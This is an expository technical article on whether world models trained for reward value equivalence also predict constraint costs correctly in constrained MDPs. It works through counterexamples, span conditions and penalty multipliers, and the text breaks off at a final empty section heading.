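# Whether reward-value-equivalent world models also preserve constraint cost

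## What is a constrained decision problem, and when is a world model value-equivalent?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which agents learn how to act from the rewards that follow their actions. Some of these agents plan or train a policy using a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from their actions. Researchers call a world model value-equivalent when it correctly predicts how much reward different ways of acting will earn, even if it gets other things wrong. Such a model suits an agent with a single goal, but many practical problems also limit harm, such as collisions, emissions or wear. The agent then also needs correct predictions of that harm, which the model was not trained to make.

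### Rewards, costs and budgets

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. The probabilities $p$ are the dynamics. A policy $\pi$ gives each action a probability in each state; a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. Later rewards count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, so that with $\gamma = 0.95$ a reward fourteen steps away counts for about half. The reward value of a policy, starting from state $s$, is the expected discounted sum

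$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots \,\big|\, S_0 = s\big],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward that the agent receives at step $t$.

Planning algorithms usually compute this sum through the policy's Bellman operator,

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right],$$

where $A$ comes from the policy and $S'$ from the dynamics. The operator takes any guess $v$ at the values of the states and replaces it with one step of reward plus the discounted guess at the next state. Each application shrinks the largest gap between two guesses by at least the factor $\gamma$. Repeated application therefore converges to $v_\pi$ from any starting guess, and $v_\pi$ is the only function that the operator leaves unchanged.

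A constrained MDP adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, which marks harm or hazard, and a budget $q$. In the form that Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, sets out, the agent solves

$$\max_\pi\; v_\pi(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^c_\pi(s_0) \le q,$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $v^c_\pi$, the policy's cost value, is the expected discounted sum of its costs. If there are several costs, each has an inequality and a budget of its own.

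One of Rawat's worked examples is a factory with a carbon budget. The state is the warehouse stock, from 0 to 8 units, and whether demand is currently low or high. Each day the factory makes 0 to 3 units using either dirty energy, which costs 2 per unit made and emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide, or clean energy, which costs 5 and emits half a ton. The discount factor is 0.95, and the budget is 31.35 discounted tons, which is 30% of what the most profitable policy would emit. The best attainable profit is 273.0 without the budget and 186.4 with it. The policy that earns 186.4 chooses between dirty and clean energy at random in one of the states. Optimal policies for constrained MDPs are typically random in this way, whereas an unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. A constrained MDP may need a mixture of deterministic policies, with at most one more policy than there are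 constraints.

It is easy to run together the cost function, the cost value and the dynamics, and the factory helps to keep them apart. Its cost function is the table of emission rates, which an engineer could copy from a data sheet. The cost value belongs to a whole policy: a standard learning algorithm that Rawat ran without the constraint ended up with a policy that emits about 99 discounted tons. Between the two stand the dynamics, the way stock and demand change from day to day, because they determine how often a policy finds itself in a state where it burns dirty fuel. The budget limits the cost value. A model can have every emission rate right and still misjudge it, for example by getting wrong how long a spell of high demand lasts; it then adds up correct rates over the wrong days. In symbols, the cost value satisfies its own Bellman equation,

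$$v^c_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[c(s,A) + \gamma\, v^c_\pi(S')\right],$$

in which $c$ has taken the place of $r$ while the dynamics are the same.

### Training a model for its use

An agent seldom has the true $r$ and $p$. It learns approximations $\tilde r$ and $\tilde p$ from recorded transitions, and somebody has to decide what counts as a good approximation. The traditional answer is maximum likelihood: choose the model under which the recorded next states are most probable. With enough data this amounts to minimizing

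$$\mathbb{E}_{(S,A)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid S,A)\,\|\,\tilde p(\cdot \mid S,A)\big)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of states and actions in the data and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Nothing in this expression depends on what the agent will use the model for. If the observations are camera images, the likelihood depends on the texture of the road and the shape of the clouds as well as on the position of the other cars.

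For a model of unlimited capacity this would be wasteful but harmless, since a perfect model serves every purpose, including the prediction of costs. Real models have a limited number of parameters, and accuracy on the clouds can come at the expense of accuracy on the cars. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a model should spend its capacity on what planning requires. They proposed a loss that compares Bellman updates instead of next states:

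$$\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\big\|\mathcal{T}_\pi v-\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v\big\|.$$

Here $\Pi$ is a set of policies, $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of functions of the state, and $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ is the Bellman operator of the learned model. Two models that predict quite different next states have the same loss if those states have the same average value under every function in $\mathcal{V}$.

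Grimm and colleagues proved that the two losses can select different models from the same class. Even when the class contains a model with zero value-equivalence loss, the maximum-likelihood choice may be another model, with errors on the very policies and functions that matter. To compare the losses in experiments, they collected transitions with a policy that acts uniformly at random, fitted models of restricted size, planned with each model and ran the resulting policy in the true environment. In a grid world of four connected rooms and a game of catching a falling object, they capped the rank of the transition matrix. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the models were neural networks with similar caps. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies in all three tasks. In the first two, they did better across the model sizes compared, by the widest margin where the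 cap was tightest. This is good evidence for the argument about capacity, but it concerns only reward, because the experiments included no constraint costs.

### From value equivalence to proper value equivalence

The definition behind the loss is exact. Two models are value-equivalent (VE) with respect to $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ if

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v=\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad\text{for all } \pi\in\Pi \text{ and all } v\in\mathcal{V}.$$

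The two sets define the model's intended use. Adding policies or functions can rule out models, and if $\Pi$ contains all policies and $\mathcal{V}$ all functions, only the true environment remains. A model that agrees with the environment on a finite list of functions also agrees on all their linear combinations, so a new function narrows the choice of models only if it is not one of those combinations.

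This leaves the designer with two sets to choose. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, got rid of one of them by letting the operator act more than once. A model is order-$k$ value-equivalent if $k$ successive applications give the right result:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^{\,k} v=\mathcal{T}_\pi^{\,k} v \quad\text{for all } \pi\in\Pi \text{ and all } v\in\mathcal{V}.$$

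The requirement concerns only the outcome after $k$ steps, so errors along the way may cancel. If the functions in $\mathcal{V}$ stay in $\mathcal{V}$ under Bellman updates, every order-$k$ model also qualifies at any multiple of $k$. As $k$ grows without limit, the starting function ceases to matter, because repeated updates converge to the value function from anywhere. What remains is proper value equivalence (PVE):

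$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi \quad\text{for all } \pi\in\Pi,$$

where $\tilde v_\pi$ is the value function of $\pi$ in the model. One need not run the model forever to check this. If a single application of the model's operator leaves the true $v_\pi$ unchanged, then $v_\pi$ is the operator's only fixed point and hence equals $\tilde v_\pi$.

PVE is a much weaker requirement than modeling the environment correctly. Even when $\Pi$ contains all policies, many different models usually satisfy it, and they can ignore features of the state that don't affect reward. In a version of the four-room grid world, Grimm and colleagues found a PVE model with many diagonal moves that the real grid does not allow. The errors canceled out, so every policy still had its true value.

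Such a model still suffices for unconstrained planning. Grimm and colleagues proved that if a model is PVE for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is optimal in the environment. For deterministic policies in a finite MDP the reason is easy to check. Let $\tilde\pi$ be optimal in the model and $\pi^*$ optimal in the environment. Then, in every state,

$$v_{\tilde\pi}=\tilde v_{\tilde\pi}\;\ge\;\tilde v_{\pi^*}=v_{\pi^*}.$$

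The equalities hold because both policies have their true values in the model, and the inequality holds because $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy in the model. If instead the model's value for each deterministic policy is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, the chosen policy falls short of the optimum by at most $2\varepsilon$.

The condition on the policies is demanding because, without further information about the environment, omitting even one deterministic policy can void the guarantee. That policy may be the only optimal one, and the model may undervalue it. The factory has 18 states and 8 actions, which makes $8^{18}$, or about 18 quadrillion, deterministic policies. The condition also doesn't cover randomized policies. Grimm and colleagues constructed a three-state environment and a model of it that values all deterministic policies correctly but some randomized ones wrongly.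 Leaving out randomized policies is an advantage in ordinary planning because more models qualify. When Grimm and colleagues capped the rank of the model in the grid world, training for deterministic policies only gave better plans than training for all policies. But the omission can be a drawback in a constrained problem, where the best policy may be randomized, as it is in the factory.

### How MuZero and its successors train

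The best-known system of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules, and set a new record on a suite of 57 Atari games. An encoder turns past observations into a latent state, the model's internal state. A dynamics function takes the latent state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. A prediction function computes a policy and a value from the latent state. To choose a move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible action sequences inside the model.

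For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded experience, encodes its beginning and rolls the model forward for $K=5$ steps with the actions that the agent really took. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[L_{\text{reward}}(\hat r_k, r_k)+L_{\text{value}}(\hat v_k, z_k)+L_{\text{policy}}(\hat\pi_k, \pi_k)\Big],$$

where a hat marks what the model predicts for step $k$.

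The first term compares the predicted reward $\hat r_k$ with the observed reward $r_k$. The second compares the predicted value $\hat v_k$ with a target $z_k$, which is the final result in board games and, in Atari, the sum of the next few discounted rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. The third compares the predicted policy $\hat\pi_k$ with $\pi_k$, the policy found by the tree search. The loss has no term for the observations, so the latent state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the screen or correspond to the true state of the game.

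Grimm and colleagues connected this loss to PVE in their 2021 paper. For the policy $\pi$ that generated the data, and a simplified loss $\ell$ with only the reward and value terms, they derived

$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\big[\ell(S_t)\big]\;\ge\;\big\|v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^{\,K}v_\pi\big\|_{d_\pi}^2,$$

where $C$ is a positive constant and $d_\pi$ weights states by how often $\pi$ visits them. The right-hand side is the squared PVE error for $\pi$: it is zero if $K$ steps in the model leave the true value function unchanged. The derivation has two steps. The loss compares individual samples, and the average squared gap between samples is at least as large as the squared gap between their averages, so a small loss implies that the model's expected rewards and values are close to the true ones. The triangle inequality then splits the PVE error into the error of the value estimates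 and the disagreement between $K$ steps in the model and $K$ steps in the environment, and the loss controls both.

The derivation assumes squared errors, although MuZero uses cross-entropy on Atari. It also equates the value targets from the search with the value network's own output, and assumes that the largest error in the value estimates is at most a constant multiple of the average one. The bound works in one direction only, since a model with a small PVE error can have a large loss. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that if the model is stochastic, the expected value loss also contains the variance of the values it predicts. Training can then reduce the loss by making the predictions less variable instead of more accurate, and may settle on a model with wrong values. MuZero avoids this particular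 problem because its dynamics function is deterministic. The inequality also concerns a single policy, whereas the planning guarantee requires the full set of deterministic policies. How well MuZero predicts the value of other policies is a separate, empirical question.

Planners of 2026 still train on reward and value, but most now train on other targets too. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) reports the best sample efficiency so far on two standard suites of simulated control tasks, and places its method and the rest of the TD-MPC family in the value-equivalent tradition. Its reward and value networks learn from latent states that the model has rolled forward, as in MuZero, but the model must also predict the next latent state. TD-MPC2, an earlier member of the family, has the same three parts in its objective, which *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) writes as the sum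 of latent, reward and value prediction. COMET, a tree-search planner introduced in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026), keeps MuZero's reward, value and policy targets and adds a prediction of the next state.

According to Voelcker and colleagues, the extra term is useful in practice because it lets the model learn meaningful transitions before the value estimates are accurate, which helps when rewards are rare. How much more of the environment the term makes the model represent depends on the encoder. In TD-MPC2, the encoder is trained jointly with the rest of the model, so the model has to predict only what the encoder has kept. COMET uses a frozen encoder, pretrained without rewards to split images into objects, and its latent state can include objects that have nothing to do with reward.

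Other world models are further from value equivalence. Dreamer agents are trained partly to reconstruct observations. Some recent models, such as *LaLa-World* (2026), use no reward and instead predict future states and plan toward a goal image. But when training follows MuZero's pattern, with or without the extra term, the objective does not include cost.

### The second function

Suppose a model is PVE for reward on every deterministic policy and also has the correct cost function. A planner searches the model for the deterministic policy with the highest reward value among those whose cost value is within the budget. The chain of inequalities that justified unconstrained planning now requires two more conditions. The best policy that is within budget in the environment, $\pi^*$, must also be within budget in the model, or the planner will reject it. The policy the planner selects, $\tilde\pi$,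 must be within budget in the environment as well as in the model. Both conditions concern cost values, which in the model depend on transitions that were trained against only one reward function. We therefore need to know whether a model that gives every policy its true reward value also gives every policy its true cost value.

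## Can a model get every reward value right and the cost wrong?

Yes, and an example with a single decision shows it. A robot starts cool and chooses between two actions. The action "fast" earns 1 and overheats the robot with probability 0.5, while "slow" earns 0.9 and never overheats it. The robot then takes one idle step, which earns nothing and costs 1 if the robot is hot. Including this step lets us write the cost as a function $c(s,a)$. The cost budget is 0.1, and there is no discounting.

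Suppose a model has the correct reward function, but nothing in it ever overheats. Reward depends only on the action, so the model gives every policy its true reward value, including policies that choose at random. It also gives both final states their true reward value of 0. The model is therefore proper value-equivalent (PVE) for all policies, but its cost values are wrong for every policy that ever chooses "fast".

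| Policy | Reward value, true | Reward value, model | Cost value, true | Cost value, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always fast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

In this model, "fast" has the highest reward and zero cost, so a planner picks it. The real robot then has an expected cost of 0.5, five times the budget.

### Why the exact cost function does not help

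Suppose an engineer gives the agent the exact cost function, which is 1 for a hot final state and 0 for a cool one. The agent applies it to the states the model predicts, and the model never predicts a hot one, so the agent still computes a cost value of 0.

The engineer could instead attach an average cost of 0.5 to the action "fast". That would correct the prediction, but only because the engineer has worked out the missing transition probability and written it into the cost function. If a hazard builds up over many steps, the engineer would have to work out the cost value by hand to make the same correction.

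The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a plan that looks safe can turn out harmful. In a specification error, the hazard is missing from the reward, cost or constraint that the planner uses. In a prediction error, the planner has the right criterion, but the model predicts the consequences incorrectly. The robot's error is purely a prediction error, so a better description of the harm would not fix it.

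Prediction errors can themselves arise in two places, and a theorem by Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, separates them exactly. They study teams of agents that train inside a world model which also predicts cost. For any policy, the gap between the real cost value and the model's is

$$v^c_\pi(s_0)-\tilde v^c_\pi(s_0)=\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,c-\tilde c\;+\;\gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{p}-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\big)\,\tilde v^c_\pi(S_{t+1})\Big].$$

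The outer expectation is over states and actions from the real environment, and $\tilde v^c_\pi$ is the model's prediction of the remaining cost. The difference $c-\tilde c$ is the error in the cost function. The other term is the error in the dynamics, which matters only as far as it changes the remaining cost. For "fast", the cost function contributes nothing to the gap. The predicted remaining cost averages $0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0=0.5$ over the real next states and is 0 at the predicted next state, so the dynamics account for the whole gap of 0.5.

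Shmueli and Shperberg also give a one-step example in which the entire error lies in the cost function. A safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, an unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the budget is 0. The model has the exact rewards, but its training data did not include the costly event, so it predicts no cost for either action. The agent maximizes predicted reward minus a weight times predicted cost, and the weight rises whenever the real cost exceeds the budget. Since both predicted costs are 0, the unsafe action scores 1 higher at every weight, and the agent keeps choosing it as the weight grows without limit. The overheating robot would do the same, although its cost function is correct, because its model also predicts the same cost for both actions. Measuring the real cost reveals the violation but not which action caused it.

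Measurements on trained models suggest that the learned dynamics can contribute more to errors in predicted cost than the cost function does. Shmueli and Shperberg found that in 17 of 18 training runs, the model predicted less cost over 14 steps than the agents incurred. The predictions were about a third too low in both a simulated StarCraft battle and a task with a two-legged robot. In the StarCraft task, the bias of the cost function was below 1% of the real cost, and the learned dynamics erred in the direction that would explain the shortfall. These models were trained to reconstruct observations and predict cost. Training on reward alone puts less pressure on a model to represent hazards, so the error would, if anything, be larger, but these experiments didn't measure by how much.

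### Features that no reward value depends on

The robot's model is an instance of a general construction. In their 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues consider environments whose state splits into two parts, $x$ and $y$, such that

$$v_\pi(x,y)=v_\pi(x)\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi.$$

In words, no policy in the set has a reward value that depends on $y$. Their Proposition 3 implies that a PVE model may then give $y$ dynamics of its own. The proof fixes $y$ at some value $y_0$ and leaves the rest of the environment alone:

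$$\tilde p(x',y'\mid x,y,a)=\mathbf{1}\{y'=y_0\}\;p(x'\mid x,y,a).$$

This model is PVE because its Bellman operator leaves the true value function $v_\pi$ unchanged, which is all that PVE requires. When the operator is applied to $v_\pi$, the result depends on the next state only through $v_\pi(x')$, and $x'$ has the right distribution.

For the robot, $x$ records whether it has acted and $y$ is its temperature. Fixing $y$ at "cool" gives the model in which the robot never overheats. Fixing it at "hot" gives another PVE model, in which the robot overheats even if it chooses "slow". Every policy then has a predicted cost of 1, and the planner finds none within the budget. Setting the probability of "hot" anywhere between 0 and 1 also preserves the reward values. A PVE model can therefore make a dangerous policy look safe or a safe one look dangerous, and a loss on reward values is the same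 for all of these models.

Grimm and colleagues call such features superfluous and give the background of an image as an example. That description is fair when the agent has only one goal, but a constraint can make the same feature essential. The factory with the carbon budget is less exposed to this problem because its state consists of stock and demand, which both affect profit. If the harm from its emissions also depended on the wind, which has no effect on profit, a PVE model for profit could predict that the wind always blows in one direction.

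The counterexample is limited, however, because the condition on $v_\pi$ must hold for every policy in $\Pi$. Temperature does not affect the reward the robot can get, but a policy may still choose actions based on temperature.

### Policies that react to the hazard

Let the robot act twice, with the same two choices each time, and let it observe its temperature in between. Heat has no effect on earnings, and each action sets the temperature anew. Consider the policy "fast, then slow if hot, otherwise fast". Its true reward value is

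$$1+0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 1=1.95.$$

In the model where nothing overheats, the robot never slows down, so the same policy is worth 2.0 and the model is no longer PVE for all policies. Temperature still doesn't affect reward directly, but under this policy it affects the robot's speed, which changes the reward.

The argument works for any finite-horizon problem with time-indexed states, where each state includes the time and so can't occur twice in one run. Assume that the model also moves forward one time step at each transition and gives every deterministic policy its true reward value in every state. Let $s'$ be a possible next state after action $a$ in state $s$. If two actions at $s'$ have different reward values when the same policy follows both, then the model must have the correct probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$.

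To prove it, take two policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, that both choose $a$ in $s$ and differ only in $s'$, where each takes one of the two actions. Their immediate rewards in $s$ are equal. Their values are also equal in every other state that could follow $s$, because no run can reach $s'$ from there. Subtracting the two Bellman equations leaves

$$v_{\pi_1}(s)-v_{\pi_2}(s)=\gamma\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[v_{\pi_1}(s')-v_{\pi_2}(s')\big].$$

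The same equation holds in the model, with $\tilde p$ in place of $p$ and the model's values in place of the true ones. By assumption those values equal the true ones, and the bracket is not zero, so $\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)=p(s'\mid s,a)$. The proof holds even if the model's reward function is wrong, because the immediate reward cancels.

For the robot, "always fast" is worth 2.0 and the policy that slows down when hot is worth 1.95. The difference between them is 0.05 at the start and 0.1 in the hot state. Dividing 0.05 by 0.1 gives 0.5, the true probability of overheating.

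The time index keeps the change in $s'$ from affecting values elsewhere. Any finite-horizon problem satisfies the condition once the state includes a clock. Without a clock, the argument can fail. It fails in the three-state environment of Grimm and colleagues described earlier, where an agent can return to the same states.

#### How precise the values must be

Exact equality is a strong assumption. If all four values in the model are off by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two actions' values in $s'$, the same subtraction gives

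$$\big|\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\,(2/\gamma+2)}{|\Delta|}.$$

With $\Delta=0.1$ and no discounting, the bound reaches 1 at $\varepsilon=0.025$, so it doesn't limit the probability when $\varepsilon$ is that large or larger. In the two-step task, the model in which nothing overheats gets the reward value of any policy wrong by at most 0.05, out of a total of about 2. That is a squared error of at most 0.0025, which is easy to overlook in training, even though the model's probability of overheating after "fast" is off by 0.5.

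*Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025) gives a closely related condition for recovering the next state from a single value function. State values must differ by more than some $\delta$, and the error in the values must be below $\delta/(2/\gamma+2)$, or roughly a quarter of $\delta$ when $\gamma$ is close to 1. This method can't distinguish states with equal values. In both results, detecting a hazard that makes little difference to reward requires very accurate values.

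#### Hazards that end the task

The proof also requires that the agent still has a choice to make after the hazard occurs. The robot has no more actions after its second, so matching every policy's reward value determines the probability of overheating after the first action but not after the second. If the cost still depends on the final temperature, the model can match every reward value and get the cost wrong.

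In a long task, one unconstrained step may not matter much, but some hazards, such as wrecking a car, end the task whenever they occur. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves that such cases can leave the dynamics undetermined. In its construction, one state can lead to three absorbing states, which the agent can never leave. For any reward function that depends only on the state, several sets of transition probabilities give identical values for all policies and all discount factors.

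To see the effect on cost, suppose that the three absorbing states earn 0, 1 and 2 per step, and that the state earning 0 is a wreck. An action leads to these states with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in the environment, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 in the model. The average reward is 1 per step in both cases, so the reward values agree at every discount factor. But the model's probability of a wreck is a third of the true one. A wreck does reduce reward in this example, but the model also underestimates the probability of the best outcome, and the two errors cancel.

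This compensation would be impossible with only two outcomes. If ending hot also reduced the robot's reward by 0.3, a model with the right reward function could predict the average loss of 0.15 only if it had the correct probability of overheating, 0.5. A reward that reflects the hazard can therefore keep the cost value correct, but this can fail when a third outcome lets errors in the probabilities cancel in the average reward.

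Adding goals helps determine the dynamics where adding policies does not. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* contrasts its negative result with the case of several reward functions, which can determine the dynamics. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the agent's behavior. It considers an agent that can pursue a rich set of goals, such as making a certain transition happen at most $k$ times in $n$ attempts, or more than $k$ times. The agent's choice between these two goals reveals how likely it takes the transition to be. A single reward function constrains the model far less, and a cost function is in effect a second goal.

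#### Agents that cannot react

The reactive-policy argument assumes that the agent can follow the policies in question. An agent acts on its latent state, so if its encoder omits heat, its second action can't depend on heat and it can't follow "slow if hot". In the two-step task, this leaves four deterministic policies, with reward values of 2.0, 1.9, 1.9 and 1.8, and the model in which nothing overheats gets all four right. If $\Pi$ contains only policies that ignore temperature, the condition of Proposition 3 holds again, and the model can be wrong about temperature in any way and still get every reward value right.

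An encoder trained only to predict reward can leave out the temperature as long as no policy uses it, and no policy can use it while it is left out, so the omission can sustain itself. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes how encoders can map safe and unsafe states to the same latent state. Shmueli and Shperberg say that nothing would push their latent state to encode cost if the model did not predict it. That claim is too strong for their own model, which also reconstructs observations and would therefore retain a visible temperature gauge, but it is accurate for a model without reconstruction.

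Even a robot with a complete encoder may never produce the contrast. The highest-reward policy is "always fast", whatever the temperature. A policy that explores by choosing uniformly at random also ignores temperature, and its value is 1.9 in both the environment and the model. The MuZero loss controls the value error only for the policy that generated the data. Exposing the error requires a policy that slows down when hot, and training on reward alone gives an agent no incentive to adopt one.

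### When the cost value is right anyway

A reward-trained model can still get cost right. From here on, we assume the model has the correct reward and cost functions, so only its dynamics can be wrong. Two conditions then guarantee that its cost values are correct.

One is that cost value is an affine function of reward value. This means that there are two fixed numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with

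$$v^c_\pi(s)=\alpha\,v_\pi(s)+\beta$$

for every policy in $\Pi$ and every state. Substituting this into the Bellman equation for cost gives $c_\pi=\alpha\,r_\pi+(1-\gamma)\beta$, where $c_\pi$ and $r_\pi$ are the policy's average immediate cost and reward in each state. The second relation does not involve the dynamics, so it holds in the model too. The model's cost value is then $\alpha\tilde v_\pi+\beta$, and since $\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi$, it is correct.

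The relation must hold in every state. In the one-step example, all policies satisfy $v^c_\pi=5v_\pi-4.5$ at the start, but the model still gets their costs wrong. The relation fails in the final states, where hot and cool have the same reward value and different costs.

When the affine condition holds, the constrained problem adds little to the unconstrained one. If $\alpha$ is positive, cost rises linearly with reward, so the budget is a cap on reward. If $\alpha$ is negative, the policy that earns the most also costs the least, so the constraint is redundant unless no policy can satisfy it. If $\alpha$ is zero, all policies cost the same.

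A theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) suggests that a reward roughly in line with safety is not nearly as good as the case of negative $\alpha$. Over the set of all stationary policies, if no change of policy raises the value of one reward function while lowering the value of another, then the two functions rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. For reward and negative cost, this means that some change of policy raises both reward and cost, unless the two rank policies identically or one of them is constant across policies.

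#### The span condition

The other condition uses order-one value equivalence, which compares single Bellman updates. With the correct reward function, order-one equivalence for a function $v$ and a policy $\pi$ means that the model predicts the right average of $v$ over the next state:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p,\pi}[v(S')]=\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}[v(S')].$$

A model that agrees with the environment on a list of functions also agrees with it on their span, the set of all their linear combinations (part of Proposition 1 in Grimm et al., 2020). Suppose the span contains the true cost value $v^c_\pi$. The model then predicts the correct average of $v^c_\pi$ over the next state. With the correct immediate cost, the model's Bellman operator for cost leaves $v^c_\pi$ unchanged, so $v^c_\pi$ is also the model's cost value.

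Under the same proposition, proved by Grimm and colleagues, a model that is order-one equivalent for a list of policies is also equivalent for every policy that mixes them, even in proportions that differ between states. If there are finitely many actions, listing one policy per action is enough to cover all policies, including randomized ones. PVE for deterministic policies does not automatically cover randomized ones.

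In the one-step example, the reward value functions are 0 in both final states, so every linear combination of them is too. The cost value is 1 in the hot state and 0 in the cool one, so it lies outside their span, and order-one equivalence for the reward values does not guarantee equivalence for the cost value. Requiring equivalence for the cost value as well would force the model to assign the correct probability to the hot state.

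In the two-step task, the policy that slows down when the robot is hot supplies the missing function. After the first action, that policy is worth 0.9 if the robot is hot and 1 if it is cool, while "always fast" is worth 1 in both cases. The difference between the two value functions is 0.1 when hot and 0 when cool, which is 0.1 times the missing function. This is why matching the values of both policies determined the probability of overheating after the first action.

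One practical way to meet the condition is to use the features from which the agent builds its value estimates. Grimm and colleagues point out that if those estimates are linear combinations of fixed features, order-one equivalence for the features covers every value function the agent can represent. A designer who builds cost values from the same features also gets them right, provided that the features can express the true cost values. Features that ignore temperature, for example, can't express the values of a cost that depends on it. Without suitable features, the designer has to find functions whose span contains the cost values before knowing what those values are.

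### Folding the cost into the reward

A common shortcut is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward and train an ordinary agent on $r-\lambda c$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ sets the price of cost. A model that is PVE for this combined reward satisfies

$$\tilde v_\pi-\lambda\,\tilde v^c_\pi=v_\pi-\lambda\,v^c_\pi.$$

The equation preserves the combination and leaves each part free to be wrong, as long as the errors cancel.

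In the original one-step example, a penalty is enough to force the right probability of overheating. The reward function is correct and depends only on the action, so any positive $\lambda$ makes the hot state worse than the cool one. But the penalty can fail if a run that overheats the robot also finishes early and the hot final state earns a bonus of 1 for this. At $\lambda=1$ the bonus and the penalty cancel, and both final states have a combined value of 0. The model in which nothing overheats then gives "fast" its true combined value of 1, but it puts the reward value at 1 instead of 1.5 and the cost value at 0 instead of 0.5.

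Many agents would learn $r-\lambda c$ as a single number instead of learning separate reward and cost functions, so their models contain even less information about the budget. In the original example, with $\lambda=1$, such a model only has to predict that "fast" is worth 0.5, not that this is earnings of 1 minus an expected penalty of 0.5.

Penalties have a further weakness that does not depend on the model. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a coefficient sets a rate of exchange between the objective and the constraint, whereas the requirement is to stay within a given level. In one of their examples, the task is to minimize $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. Every coefficient yields one of the two endpoints. One endpoint breaks the limit, and the other satisfies it but makes the objective worse than necessary. The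 robot example has a similar problem even with a perfect model. Below $\lambda=0.2$ the best choice is "fast", above it the best choice is "slow", and at exactly 0.2 all policies tie, so no penalty singles out the best policy within the budget, which chooses "fast" a fifth of the time.

Finding a workable coefficient can also take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven training runs to make a neural network meet a sparsity target using a penalty. In Shmueli and Shperberg's StarCraft battle, with eight units per side, the cost was 5.28 with a coefficient of 0 and 1.75 with a coefficient of 1. With a coefficient of 5, the agents avoided combat and never won. The cost then reached its maximum of 8, because surviving units also count toward it when enemies remain.

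#### Two multipliers

Although one penalty isn't enough to recover the cost value, two are. Suppose that the same model matches the combined values of a policy at two different multipliers, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$:

$$v_\pi-\lambda_1 v^c_\pi=\tilde v_\pi-\lambda_1\tilde v^c_\pi,$$

$$v_\pi-\lambda_2 v^c_\pi=\tilde v_\pi-\lambda_2\tilde v^c_\pi.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)\,v^c_\pi=(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)\,\tilde v^c_\pi$, so $v^c_\pi=\tilde v^c_\pi$. Substituting this into either line gives $v_\pi=\tilde v_\pi$. In the example with the bonus, the model in which nothing overheats passes at $\lambda=1$ but fails at $\lambda=2$, where the true value of "fast" is 0.5 and the model still gives 1.

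The two multipliers should be far apart. If each combined value is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the cost value can be off by as much as $2\varepsilon/|\lambda_2-\lambda_1|$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, multipliers of 0 and 1 limit the cost error to 0.02, while multipliers of 1 and 1.1 allow an error of 0.2, which is twice the robot's budget.

The result also requires one model to match both combinations for the same policies. Methods that adjust the multiplier try many values of $\lambda$ during training, but they don't meet this requirement if the model fits only the latest combination and loses accuracy on earlier ones. Learning reward value and cost value separately is simpler. Shmueli and Shperberg do this in their value estimates, so that both remain valid when $\lambda$ changes. SPOWL, a value-equivalent world model introduced in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model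 Learning* (2025), also has separate networks for reward, reward value, cost and cost value, all of which take the same latent state as input.

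## What must a model match to solve a constrained problem?

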